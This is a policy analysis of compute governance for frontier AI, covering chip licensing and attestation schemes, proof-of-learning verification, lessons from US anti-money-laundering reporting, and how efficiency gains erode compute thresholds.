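To request a licence renewal, the chip generates a random number. The authority issues the new licence by signing that number together with an allowance of time or operations. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer permanently built into its circuits. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence or copying one from another chip. Once the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down.

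Ansari describes a RAND Corporation scheme in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance, so a training run that should take 90 days would take almost 25 years. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but those locks don't have to withstand attempts by a government with a laboratory to break them.

Another design makes the lock harder to remove by spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling circuitry that the chip needs. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take less than half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but the blocks have no protective enclosure.

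The authority would learn which chip is requesting a renewal and when. If the licence allows a set number of operations, each renewal also shows roughly how much computation the chip has done since the last one. A time-based licence doesn't reveal this. Neither type of licence needs to reveal what the customer ran.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. Work begun now would therefore have little effect before mid-2032. The political obstacle may be greater, since many states will not accept chips that a foreign government can switch off.

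### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes a version of the licence that would treat every owner alike. In *d/acc* (2025), he says he would first choose to regulate AI by making its users, deployers and developers legally liable. If he became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would want the ability to cut the available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years, to give people time to prepare for a dangerous system.

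Each new industrial AI chip would contain a trusted module that lets it run only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no military affiliation. The same three signatures would authorise every chip in the world and would not be tied to a particular device, so there would be no practical way to keep one customer's chips running while the rest stopped.

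This scheme is unusually good for privacy because the three bodies could publish their signatures for anyone to download and would not need to know which chips exist or what they are running. But it achieves this by giving up on verification. The signatures could be used only to slow or stop computing, not to check anything about a particular training run.

Buterin would exempt consumer hardware because he wants no "spy chips or kill switches in consumer laptops", and because a 90 to 99 percent cut in computing power doesn't require them. He adds that having to go online once a week for a signature is annoying enough that the public would resist any attempt to extend the scheme to home computers.

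He also argues that the all-or-nothing rule would make it hard to exempt armies, which he considers the most likely builders of a catastrophic superintelligence. The scheme is weakest at the factory, where a government could order chips without the module, which inspectors would then have to find. The 20 million chips already in use have no module, so a pause could not cut computing power by 90 percent until new chips had replaced or vastly outnumbered them. The rule would also stop harmless work, such as medical research, on industrial hardware, so the three bodies might be reluctant to use it.

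Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today.

Officials could also limit training by restricting how fast chips exchange data, without having them report anything about their work. BIS once asked for comments on a limit of less than 1 gigabyte per second between chips outside an approved group, which would make it hard to join many groups into a cluster for frontier training. Ansari rates this approach speculative because no such chips exist and nobody has worked out which limit would stop frontier training without crippling scientific computing. Newer training methods also need less communication between chips, which could make a limit less effective.

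### Attesting what a chip runs

An official needs some information about a developer's work to check whether the developer has obeyed a rule. Remote attestation aims to provide a small, reliable piece of that information. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that protects code and data from other software and even from the machine's owner.

Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that Nvidia has signed the firmware. It can then produce a signed report on the software it has loaded. The report can identify a program by its hash, a short number that changes if the program is altered even slightly. An official who knows the hash of an approved program can look for it in the report without seeing the data the program processes.

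If the approved program counts operations during training, the developer could send the regulator the total and the signed report while keeping the model, code and data private. A developer could also prove that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, or that it did not use a forbidden dataset. Cloud companies already sell this technology as confidential computing, and attestation could let customers prove a statement without exposing their data.

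The technology is not ready for frontier training, which uses thousands of chips. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that Nvidia's version did not yet protect jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that a later generation would. The H100 also has counters for operations, memory use and data traffic, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and the owner can access them through the firmware. They might be good enough for overseeing a cooperative company under domestic law, but a rival state would have the motive and the means to falsify their readings.

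Security researchers have broken the sealed environments of ordinary processors several times. An attacker with physical access to the hardware can sometimes infer secrets from its power use or timing. Cloud companies designed their defences mainly against other tenants and remote hackers, who can't take the machine apart.

A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a second processor, called the guarantee processor, beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. Every instruction and all data going in or out would pass through this second processor. It could count the operations in a training run, record fingerprints of the data and check the result against a rule. If somebody opened the enclosure, it would erase its keys or permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

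Checking compliance locally protects privacy because the guarantee processor has access to everything but might send the regulator only a confirmation that a run stayed below the limit. Its designers want to use open-source security components so that outsiders can check its logic. They are confident that some variant is feasible, but say that early versions may need weaker security and simpler rules, and that strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip. Putting all the protection in one enclosure also gives attackers a single target.

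### Proofs about a training run

Cryptographic methods are meant to prove what happened in a training run from a record of it. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced and Ansari summarises, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's parameters and records which data it used between snapshots. A verifier picks a few of these intervals, repeats the training computation for each from the earlier snapshot with the same data, and checks that the result matches the later one.

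At two bytes per parameter, one snapshot of a trillion-parameter model's weights takes 2 terabytes, and 10,000 snapshots take 20 petabytes. The developer can keep the snapshots and give the verifier only their hashes, which are typically 32 bytes each. If the developer later swaps a snapshot, its hash will no longer match the one the verifier has. In a scheme by Shavit, the chip's firmware saves the snapshots and computes the hashes. Inspectors later compare the developer's account with logs from a random sample of chips.

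Random checks keep the verifier's cost down. If a developer has falsified a share f of the stretches and the verifier repeats k of them, the chance of catching at least one false stretch is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1 percent of the stretches in a training run are falsified and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of catching at least one falsified stretch is about 95 percent. If the run has 10,000 stretches, the verifier repeats only 3 percent of the computation. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, though, that is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take nearly 1,000 H100s 90 days and is three times the amount of training that the draft treaty would ban.

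The verifier also has to see the snapshots and the data used in the stretches of training it repeats, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. In theory, the developer could avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. It could then prove that it had trained a model as declared without showing anyone the parameters. Shavit considers such proofs too computationally inefficient for large training runs. He suggests that the two sides build a neutral cluster that they both trust and repeat the chosen stretches there. The secrets would still leave the developer's building, but they would go only to a machine that neither side controls alone.

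### Privacy and proof

The table compares what each mechanism would reveal. The ratings are Ansari's.

| Mechanism | What leaves the chip | Who receives it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location by delay | A signed reply, from which the server works out a maximum distance | Operator of the landmark servers | Near-term in software |
| Expiring licence | Chip identity and a random number, perhaps also usage | Licensing authority | Needs research and development |
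| Remote attestation | Signed report with a fingerprint of the software | Regulator or other verifier | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG | Potentially only yes or no | Regulator or treaty body | Needs research and development |
| Training record | Hashes, then snapshots and data for the stretches checked | Inspectors or a neutral cluster | Needs research and development |

Ansari describes evidence and confidentiality as "competing requirements". They do compete when an inspector reads a developer's code, but zero-knowledge proofs show that they don't compete in all verification. If the claim is precise and both sides trust the hardware and the records, a verifier can be certain whether the claim is true and learn nothing else.

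Regulators will usually need more than a proof of compliance, because a proof covers only the chips that take part. A developer could prove that 10,000 chips obeyed the rules while training a forbidden model on another 5,000. To rule that out, officials need a register of chips and an account of what each was doing, or at least outside evidence such as the building's power use. This information concerns hardware more than people, but a perfectly private system would not collect it.

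A machine must also be able to check the claim. It can check whether a computation used fewer than 10²⁵ operations or whether a chip is within 1,000 km of Frankfurt, but not whether a model is dangerous. An official who suspects that a small model can help design a pathogen has to test the model or examine its training data.

Yes-or-no answers protect privacy only if officials can't keep asking new questions. Twenty answers can single out one possibility in a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A regulator that could freely load new questions into a guarantee processor might learn almost anything about a customer, one bit at a time. The law would have to limit which questions officials may ask, and the chip could enforce that limit by accepting a new question only if several independent authorities had signed it. Dividing the signing keys among authorities would also help prevent secret use of a kill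 switch.

Errors also reduce privacy. If compliant chips fail a strict location test half the time, their owners will face follow-up questions and the inspections that the test was supposed to replace.

Each side must trust hardware it did not make. The regulator fears that the owner has altered the chip, and the owner fears that the manufacturer has hidden something in it. Publishing the firmware helps reassure the owner but can't rule out a change to the circuits, which outsiders can find only by taking sample chips apart. Tamper-proof chips may be impossible to build, so Ansari would settle for chips that show evidence of tampering, the standard nuclear inspectors use. This is a more realistic goal, but someone still has to visit the datacenter to check the seals.

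## Did oversight of banks stay at the chokepoint?

The idea of KYC rules for cloud companies comes from banking. Governments have required banks to watch for crime for more than fifty years, which makes banking the best record of what happens when a state watches people through the companies they depend on. The American system began with a high reporting threshold that few people crossed. Its duties still fall on businesses rather than the public, so in that sense oversight stayed at the chokepoint. But the chokepoint has widened, and about 335,000 institutions and other filers now send in reports, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them. Banks must also identify every account holder and monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour.

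### How the duties grew

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required the Treasury to collect reports that would be highly useful to investigators, but set no dollar threshold. The Treasury proposed $5,000 in 1971, as Verafin's *Deconstructing the Currency Transaction Report* (2020) recounts, and settled on $10,000 in 1972. Banks have had to report cash transactions above that amount ever since.

The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 reporting threshold for inflation. In 1972, $10,000 was about a year's income for a typical American household. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, Congress's audit agency, puts the equivalent in 2023 at $72,880. Prices have risen by roughly a tenth since, so the figure today would be about $80,000. Inflation has lowered the threshold, without a vote, to about $1,240 in 1972 money.

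The Supreme Court upheld the cash reports in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), though Justice Lewis Powell warned that a significant extension of the reporting duty would raise difficult constitutional questions. Two years later, Powell wrote the opinion in *United States v. Miller*, which removed much of the protection customers might have had. Federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery had used subpoenas, not a warrant, to get Miller's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people's papers from unreasonable searches, did not cover these documents because they were the banks' business records and Miller had voluntarily shared the information in them, reasoning that lawyers call the third-party doctrine.

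In 1978 Congress gave bank customers some protection, including notice of many government requests, but exempted the reports that the Bank Secrecy Act requires. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to apply the doctrine to long records of a mobile phone's location, but it left *Miller* in place. American officials could therefore probably obtain a cloud company's billing records without a warrant. Code and data on a rented server may have more protection, since a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the police need a warrant to read stored email.

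A bank can file a cash report without forming any opinion of the customer, but in 1992 Congress authorised the Treasury to also require a report whenever a bank suspected a crime. Banks generally file these suspicious activity reports on transactions of $5,000 or more, and the law forbids them to tell the customer. To spot unusual transactions, a bank has to know what its customers normally do, so it has to monitor innocent customers too. A cloud company would have to do the same if it were required to look for computing that did not fit a customer's stated purpose.

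After the attacks of September 2001, the Patriot Act extended identity checks to everyone who opens a bank account, however little they deposit. It also let investigators ask thousands of institutions at once whether a suspect has an account with them. In the 2025 fiscal year, investigators made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses.

Similar rules spread abroad through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989. FATF has no legal power over any country. Instead, as *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) explains, it assesses countries against 40 recommendations and publicly names those with serious failings on a "grey list" or a blacklist. A listed country can lose investment and its banks' links to foreign banks. The fourth round of assessments covered 194 jurisdictions. A small group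 of governments has spread its rules almost everywhere without a treaty, by controlling access to something other countries need. Withholding chips from countries that reject KYC rules, as Egan and Heim suggest, would apply the same kind of pressure.

### How many reports do investigators read?

American institutions filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, about 72,000 a day combined. Staff at 464 agencies can search the reports directly.

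Investigators open few of the cash reports. GAO found that law enforcement had accessed 5.4 percent of the 167 million reports filed between 2014 and 2023 through FinCEN's portal by the end of 2023. When GAO included agencies' internal systems, it found that investigators had accessed less than 3 percent of the decade's reports during 2023. Both figures are rough because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none, or read a summary on screen without leaving a record. FinCEN's annual review gives no comparable share for suspicious activity reports.

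Reports that are never accessed may still be useful, because investigators search them as a database and cannot know in advance whose name they will need. In GAO's survey, 91 percent of law enforcement agencies called cash reports important, and 76 percent thought a higher reporting threshold would hurt their work. However, 90 percent said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and most of those said they could have done so with similar efficiency.

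Cash reports seldom start a case. At the criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), 11.7 percent of the investigations opened in 2025 began with a bank report of some kind. Cash reports accounted for 9.2 percent of those, or about one in 90 of all the investigations opened that year.

The IRS opposes a higher threshold and says the median cash report in its investigations was for only $12,000 to $12,500. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most cash reports are for small sums. GAO calculated that a $20,000 threshold would have eliminated 65 percent of those filed in 2023, so even a random sample would have a median below $20,000. Investigators were more likely to open large reports, accessing 3.4 percent of those above $50,000 in 2023 and 2.2 percent of those below.

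### Has crime fallen?

*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) gives the best-known estimate of the system's results, concluding that it affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures, in which authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. The post concludes that governments should scrap the laws, but Pol wants to redesign them.

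Pol admits that the data are "poorly validated" and that his findings cannot be definitive. The denominator is especially doubtful, because nobody has a credible estimate of how much money criminals launder, and small-time dealers and thieves spend much of their income in cash without laundering it. Fracassi and colleagues cite widely varying estimates of the share that authorities intercept or seize, from 0.1 to 1.1 percent, but even the highest is small.

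Recovered money is also a poor measure of deterrence. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) cites records that Dutch police seized from six operations that smuggled drug money to Colombia. Couriers carried packages of about €300,000 in suitcases, mostly in €500 notes. Moving the cash cost 10 to 15 percent of its value, including fees for changing small notes, couriers' pay, tickets, losses and the brokers' profit, compared with perhaps 0.5 percent for a bank transfer. Six cases are too few to show how many traffickers had to move money this way, and much of the extra cost went to other criminals, but the controls can clearly raise costs for criminals whose money nobody seizes.

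Fracassi and colleagues tried to measure the effect on crime directly. FATF schedules its assessments years ahead, and countries make more than 85 percent of their improvements during the three-year assessment period, so the researchers could compare countries under assessment with countries not yet assessed. Detected money-laundering cases rose by 31 percent. Over four years, foreign direct investment rose by 8.1 percent and cross-border trade fell by 3.7 percent. The researchers found no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking or fraud, but they could have missed a real effect because crime data are poor and four years may be too short.

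The broadest review, *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025), finds no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. It does find that the system helps the police build cases against criminal enterprises.

That would be a reasonable return for a system aimed at ordinary crime, where police can arrest a trafficker after the tenth shipment. Compute oversight is supposed to prevent a catastrophe, so it would need to catch almost every dangerous training run, and evidence that helps prosecutors afterwards is much less useful. Overseers might catch dangerous runs more easily than banks catch launderers, because there are few large runs to examine.

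### Lawful customers

A bank that earns little from an account but could face a huge fine over it may find it cheapest to close the account without investigating. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of about 250 money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. Banks also avoid whole countries. *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025), which summarises Nazzari and Reuter's review, gives the example of South Sudan, which has found it harder to raise money abroad because it failed to meet FATF's standards.

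The number of people who lose accounts this way is hard to determine. Banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report, so a customer often cannot find out why an account was closed or dispute the closure. Some people also avoid banks by choice. In a 2021 survey by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, privacy was the third most common reason people gave for not having a bank account.

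Cloud companies would face the same incentives. If the government could fine them heavily for one dangerous customer, they might turn away small foreign start-ups or biology laboratories rather than pay to check them.

### Why the system kept expanding

Inflation explains much of the growth in cash reports. GAO calculated that indexing the reporting threshold to inflation would have cut filings by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014.

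Penalties also encourage banks to report too much. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, almost all of it on TD Bank. At FinCEN's estimated cost of about $3.40 per cash report, that sum would pay for every cash report in the country for nearly 18 years. Banks told GAO that the true cost is often higher, between $10 and $81, but they still file when they don't have to. The Treasury has let them exempt some low-risk business customers since the late 1990s, but large banks rarely do, because an exemption takes more time and money than filing the report and carries a greater risk of breaking the rules.

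The threshold led banks to collect information about smaller transactions too. Customers can avoid a report by splitting $15,000 into two deposits, so the law makes such "structuring" a crime, and since 1987 banks have had to add up related transactions over a day. Some banks now record the identity of anyone who deposits $500 in cash, in case that person comes back with more. In 2023 banks filed over 500,000 suspicious activity reports about possible structuring below the threshold. A cloud customer could similarly divide a training run among several providers, and regulators could respond by asking for records of small customers to find those who are splitting large runs.

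When secrecy keeps customers from learning of a report, they cannot complain that it was wrong, and officials have no routine way to count mistakes. GAO found that FinCEN had no performance goals or measures specific to cash reports. FinCEN relies partly on a survey in which 91 percent of users who search the data call the results valuable, though it concedes that low response rates may make the survey less useful.

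The government also finds new uses for the data once it has them. The 1970 Act was meant to help criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, and the Patriot Act added intelligence work against terrorism. In its latest review, FinCEN says it used its tools to advance the administration's priorities, including fighting drug cartels and pressuring Iran. GRC Report's *FinCEN Says Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion* describes a search of 67,540 reports for signs of human smuggling. Many of these uses are worthwhile, but the same database could also help find the smugglers' customers, and a future government will decide which group to pursue.

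Officials have known for decades that banks file too many cash reports. GAO's *Money Laundering* called for fewer in 1994, and Congress ordered exemptions that year. Filings still rose by 62 percent between 2002 and 2023.

### Recent reversals

The biggest retreat was on company ownership. A law Congress passed in January 2021 required most small companies to report their real owners to FinCEN. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report.

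In October 2026 FinCEN dropped two proposed rules, one on cryptocurrency "mixers", services that pool users' coins to obscure where they came from, and one on wallets that people hold themselves (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*). In November FinCEN and the Federal Reserve abandoned a plan to make banks keep records of some cross-border transfers from $250 upwards, leaving the threshold at $3,000 (EconoTimes, 2026, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*). That threshold has not changed since 1995, and Gayed (2026), in *Regulators Dropped the $250 Transfer Rule*, calculates that $3,000 is now worth $1,359 in 1995 money.

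On 19 November, FinCEN proposed that banks no longer have to re-verify a business customer's owners each time it opens another account. Businesses open about 5.46 million accounts a year (Gayed, *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the old reporting thresholds may rise (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, would prefer to abolish the reports and require investigators to get warrants, but would otherwise raise the $10,000 threshold to at least $80,000.

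Not every change has gone that way. In September, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) described an order that requires some money-services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. That threshold is about $124 in 1972 dollars.

Most of these reversals removed rules that had never taken effect or had barely begun. The $10,000 cash report, which hundreds of agencies now rely on, has survived so far. The reversals also came from an administration that favours deregulation, not from any safeguard in the original laws. Congress did order the Treasury to review the cash threshold by January 2022, but the Treasury had not delivered its findings as of July 2024.

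### Where compute differs

| | American bank reporting | Compute oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | About 335,000 institutions and other filers | A few developers and large cloud companies, if thresholds are high |
| Whom the records describe | Nearly every household | Mainly companies, with some of their owners and staff |
| What happens to a fixed threshold | Its real value has halved about every 18 years | The cost of reaching it has halved about every two years as chips improved |
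| Reason to lower it deliberately | Some police agencies want more data | Smaller training runs may become dangerous |
| How customers avoid it | Smaller cash deposits | Several providers |

Compute oversight starts with a large advantage over bank oversight because hardly anyone needs 30,000 AI chips, while everyone needs a bank account. A high compute threshold therefore keeps the public out of the records. A mistake would usually affect a company with lawyers, which can challenge it in court. Broad identity checks like those the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would lose this advantage, because they are closer to the Patriot Act than to the $10,000 report.

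A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated much faster than the cash threshold, whose real value took 54 years to fall to an eighth. If chips keep improving at the pace that Sastry and colleagues recorded, the cost of reaching a compute threshold will fall that far in six years. A run at California's threshold would then cost about $49 million instead of $390 million. Few individuals could afford that either, so the cost could fall a long way before the threshold affected anyone but companies.

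Compute thresholds pose a harder problem because a government may have good reason to lower them. The cash threshold fell in real terms through neglect, and the Treasury could have prevented this by indexing it to prices, with little loss to investigators. Compute has no such simple index. A threshold that rose with the largest training runs would keep the number of regulated companies small, but it would stop covering older kinds of dangerous model. One that followed the smallest run capable of producing a dangerous model would fall as methods improved, bringing in more companies. Keeping both safety and the number of regulated companies constant would require some other change, such as better defences.

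Banks over-report because they may be fined for missing a launderer. Officials overseeing AI computing power would feel similar pressure, because they would have far more to fear from missing a catastrophic AI project than from collecting too many records.

### Safeguards

A compute law could limit this drift by separating the decision to lower a threshold from the decision to cover more people. For instance, a regulator might be able to adjust the FLOP figure on its own but need a new vote in the legislature before the rule could cover more than 100 companies. Legislators would then have to debate the kind of expansion that inflation caused under banking law.

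Expiry dates would help more than reviews. When the Treasury missed its review deadline, the old threshold stayed in force. Congress had put an expiry date on the Patriot Act power used to collect phone records in bulk, and that power lapsed in March 2020 when Congress failed to renew it. The Act's money-laundering rules had no such date. If compute rules had expiry dates, however, a political quarrel could also end a safeguard that still works, so a law might keep the basic duty to report large training runs and let only the more intrusive powers expire.

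Individual records need expiry dates too. Until June 2024, FinCEN kept cash reports accessible indefinitely. GAO found that investigators had accessed 5.7 percent of reports through the portal within three years of filing, 6.6 percent within five and 7.6 percent within nine. These shares come from different filing years, but they suggest that if reports were deleted after five years, investigators would miss only about an eighth of those they access within nine. Compute records might need to be kept longer, since a model can remain dangerous after its training run ends, but the name and home address of a customer's former director probably would not.

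After *Miller*, any limit on reuse would have to come from the statute. It could let officials use a cloud company's customer records to investigate dangerous AI development and require a court order for anything else, including tax and immigration cases. This limit would be easiest to write before other agencies had built their work around the data.

Regulators could also publish how many customers cloud companies reported, how many of those reports anyone examined and how many uncovered a real problem. Banks file far too many reports for officials to fully investigate each one. If there were only a few dozen compute reports a year, officials could investigate them all and tell each customer about the report once the inquiry was over. Cloud companies would also need an incentive to be selective. A regulator could give them legal protection when they document a decision not to report, so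 that filing is no longer always the safer choice.

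## How quickly do efficiency gains shrink what compute limits catch?

Cheaper chips let more developers reach a fixed compute threshold. But with better training methods, a developer can build an equally capable model using fewer operations and stay below the threshold. The second effect is worse for safety, because a regulator who relies on the threshold may never hear about the model.

### Access and performance

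Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe both trends with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars, which buy b operations at current hardware prices. Those operations produce a model with performance p, which depends on how good the algorithms are:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less to reach each year, which Pilz et al. call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. Performance here means something a researcher can measure directly, such as an image classifier's accuracy.

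The access effect can be very large. Training a classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017. By 2021 it cost $5, so the price fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

The performance effect keeps large developers ahead. By the time a small company can afford last year's best model, a large one has used the same improvements and a much bigger budget to train a better one. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the largest investors and then spread. They conclude that overseeing those investors addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

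The lead from a bigger budget matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more hardly improves them. Some dangers may have a ceiling too. If a cheap model already gives a criminal all the help he needs, a better one adds little harm.

### Frontier targets and fixed capabilities

How much the access effect matters depends on what a regulator wants to watch. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A regulator with a frontier target wants to track the most advanced systems of the day, whatever they can do. These systems need the largest clusters, so officials can keep finding them by looking for very large amounts of compute.

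A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. It stays just as dangerous when it takes less compute to develop. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

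Most misuse by malicious groups falls into this category, but recklessness by a frontier company does not, and Toner says her argument doesn't apply to the risk of AI systems taking over. But the draft treaty and Aguirre's cap are meant to prevent superintelligence, which is also a fixed level of capability. If a company could build it with 10²⁷ FLOP this year, a smaller one might manage with 10²⁶ a few years later. A lasting ban would have to stop both, which is why the treaty's drafters also want to restrict research on algorithms.

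### How long a threshold lasts

If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor F in t years:

t = ln F ÷ ln g

If efficiency triples each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today (California's threshold) will need 10²⁵ (Europe's) after 2.1 years and 10²⁴ (the treaty's proposed threshold for a ban) after 4.2.

The cost of training falls faster because chips improve too. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows 1.41 times a year. Combined with algorithms that become three times as efficient each year, this would cut the cost of training by a factor of 4.2 annually, so a $100 million run would cost $1 million after 3.2 years. If chips improved by only 1.37 times a year, it would take 3.3 years.

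The table repeats the calculation for two faster rates. One, about fourfold, is a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The other, tenfold, is a rumour mentioned in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026).

| Yearly gain from algorithms | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP | From $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
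| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 4 times | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 1.7 years |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the threefold rate has held since then, a developer could now match it with roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That training run would cost about $1.3 million at $5.60 per chip-hour and would fall below every threshold for the most dangerous models, including the one in the treaty's ban.

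### Gains that appear only at large scale

The threefold rate comes from Ho and co-authors at Epoch AI, who estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists it beside Amodei's guess and a third estimate, by Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach's group used the prices of open models, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and also got about threefold a year.

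The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the efficiency gain seems to depend on the size of the training run. The estimate by Ho and co-authors implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency was lost. This explained less than a tenfold gain, and other published results added less than another factor of ten. The combined gain is under a hundredfold, or at most 1.5 times a year.

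Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, which read text one word at a time, with transformers, which process many words at once, a switch developers began around 2017. Gundlach's team trained both kinds at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. By extrapolating to large runs, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from this switch. Small models had improved far more slowly than the headline rate.

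Davidson illustrates the same effect with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text, might be 1.1 times as efficient as older designs in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A large company training at the larger scale would then save three-quarters of its compute by adopting the design, while a university group training at the smaller scale would save less than a tenth. Even if both read about the design on the same day, the group wouldn't get the full benefit until it could afford a much larger run.

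Scale-dependent gains therefore help large developers first, which slows the spread of new capabilities and makes frontier thresholds more useful. Because these gains depend on scale, the compute needed for a capability probably won't fall at a constant rate. It might drop quickly from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, where new methods work well, and more slowly after that. In that case the four years in the table would be too short.

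If new methods help less at smaller scales, companies may not notice it in their own figures. Davidson guesses that they measure gains by how much compute the previous year's methods would have needed to match each new model. In his example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the old methods could have matched only with 10²⁶, so it records about a threefold gain. Had it tried the new methods at the previous year's scale of 10²⁵, it might have found a gain of only 2.5. The difference is small over one year, but it could be much larger for a group with a thousandth of the company's compute.

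### Better data helps small developers

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) points to data as a source of progress that small developers can use more easily. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took the publicly known method of building a language model and a public collection of training text. They trained models using different combinations of method and data, such as the 2019 method with 2025 data, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored each model on ten fairly easy tests.

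At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, or 1.9 times as efficient each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would take more than seven years to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

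Anyone can download a better public dataset, and small models benefit greatly from carefully selected data because they have little room for useless text. Patel and Han suspect that large models gain less, since they can absorb huge amounts of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. They also warn against dismissing the work on model design. Much of it was meant to make huge runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable, which matters mainly to people who own huge clusters.

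The experiment's largest runs would take one H100 about seven hours, and California's threshold is ten million times that much compute. The experiment covers only public methods and pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It is better evidence about what a small group can do from scratch than about progress at OpenAI. Such a group may not need to start from scratch if it can modify an open-weight model or train on a stronger model's answers.

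### Did pretraining speed up in 2026?

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave rare evidence from inside a leading company by disclosing the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and notes the probability it gives to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token (a word or part of a word) in a large sample, then takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. The average is the loss, also called log-perplexity.

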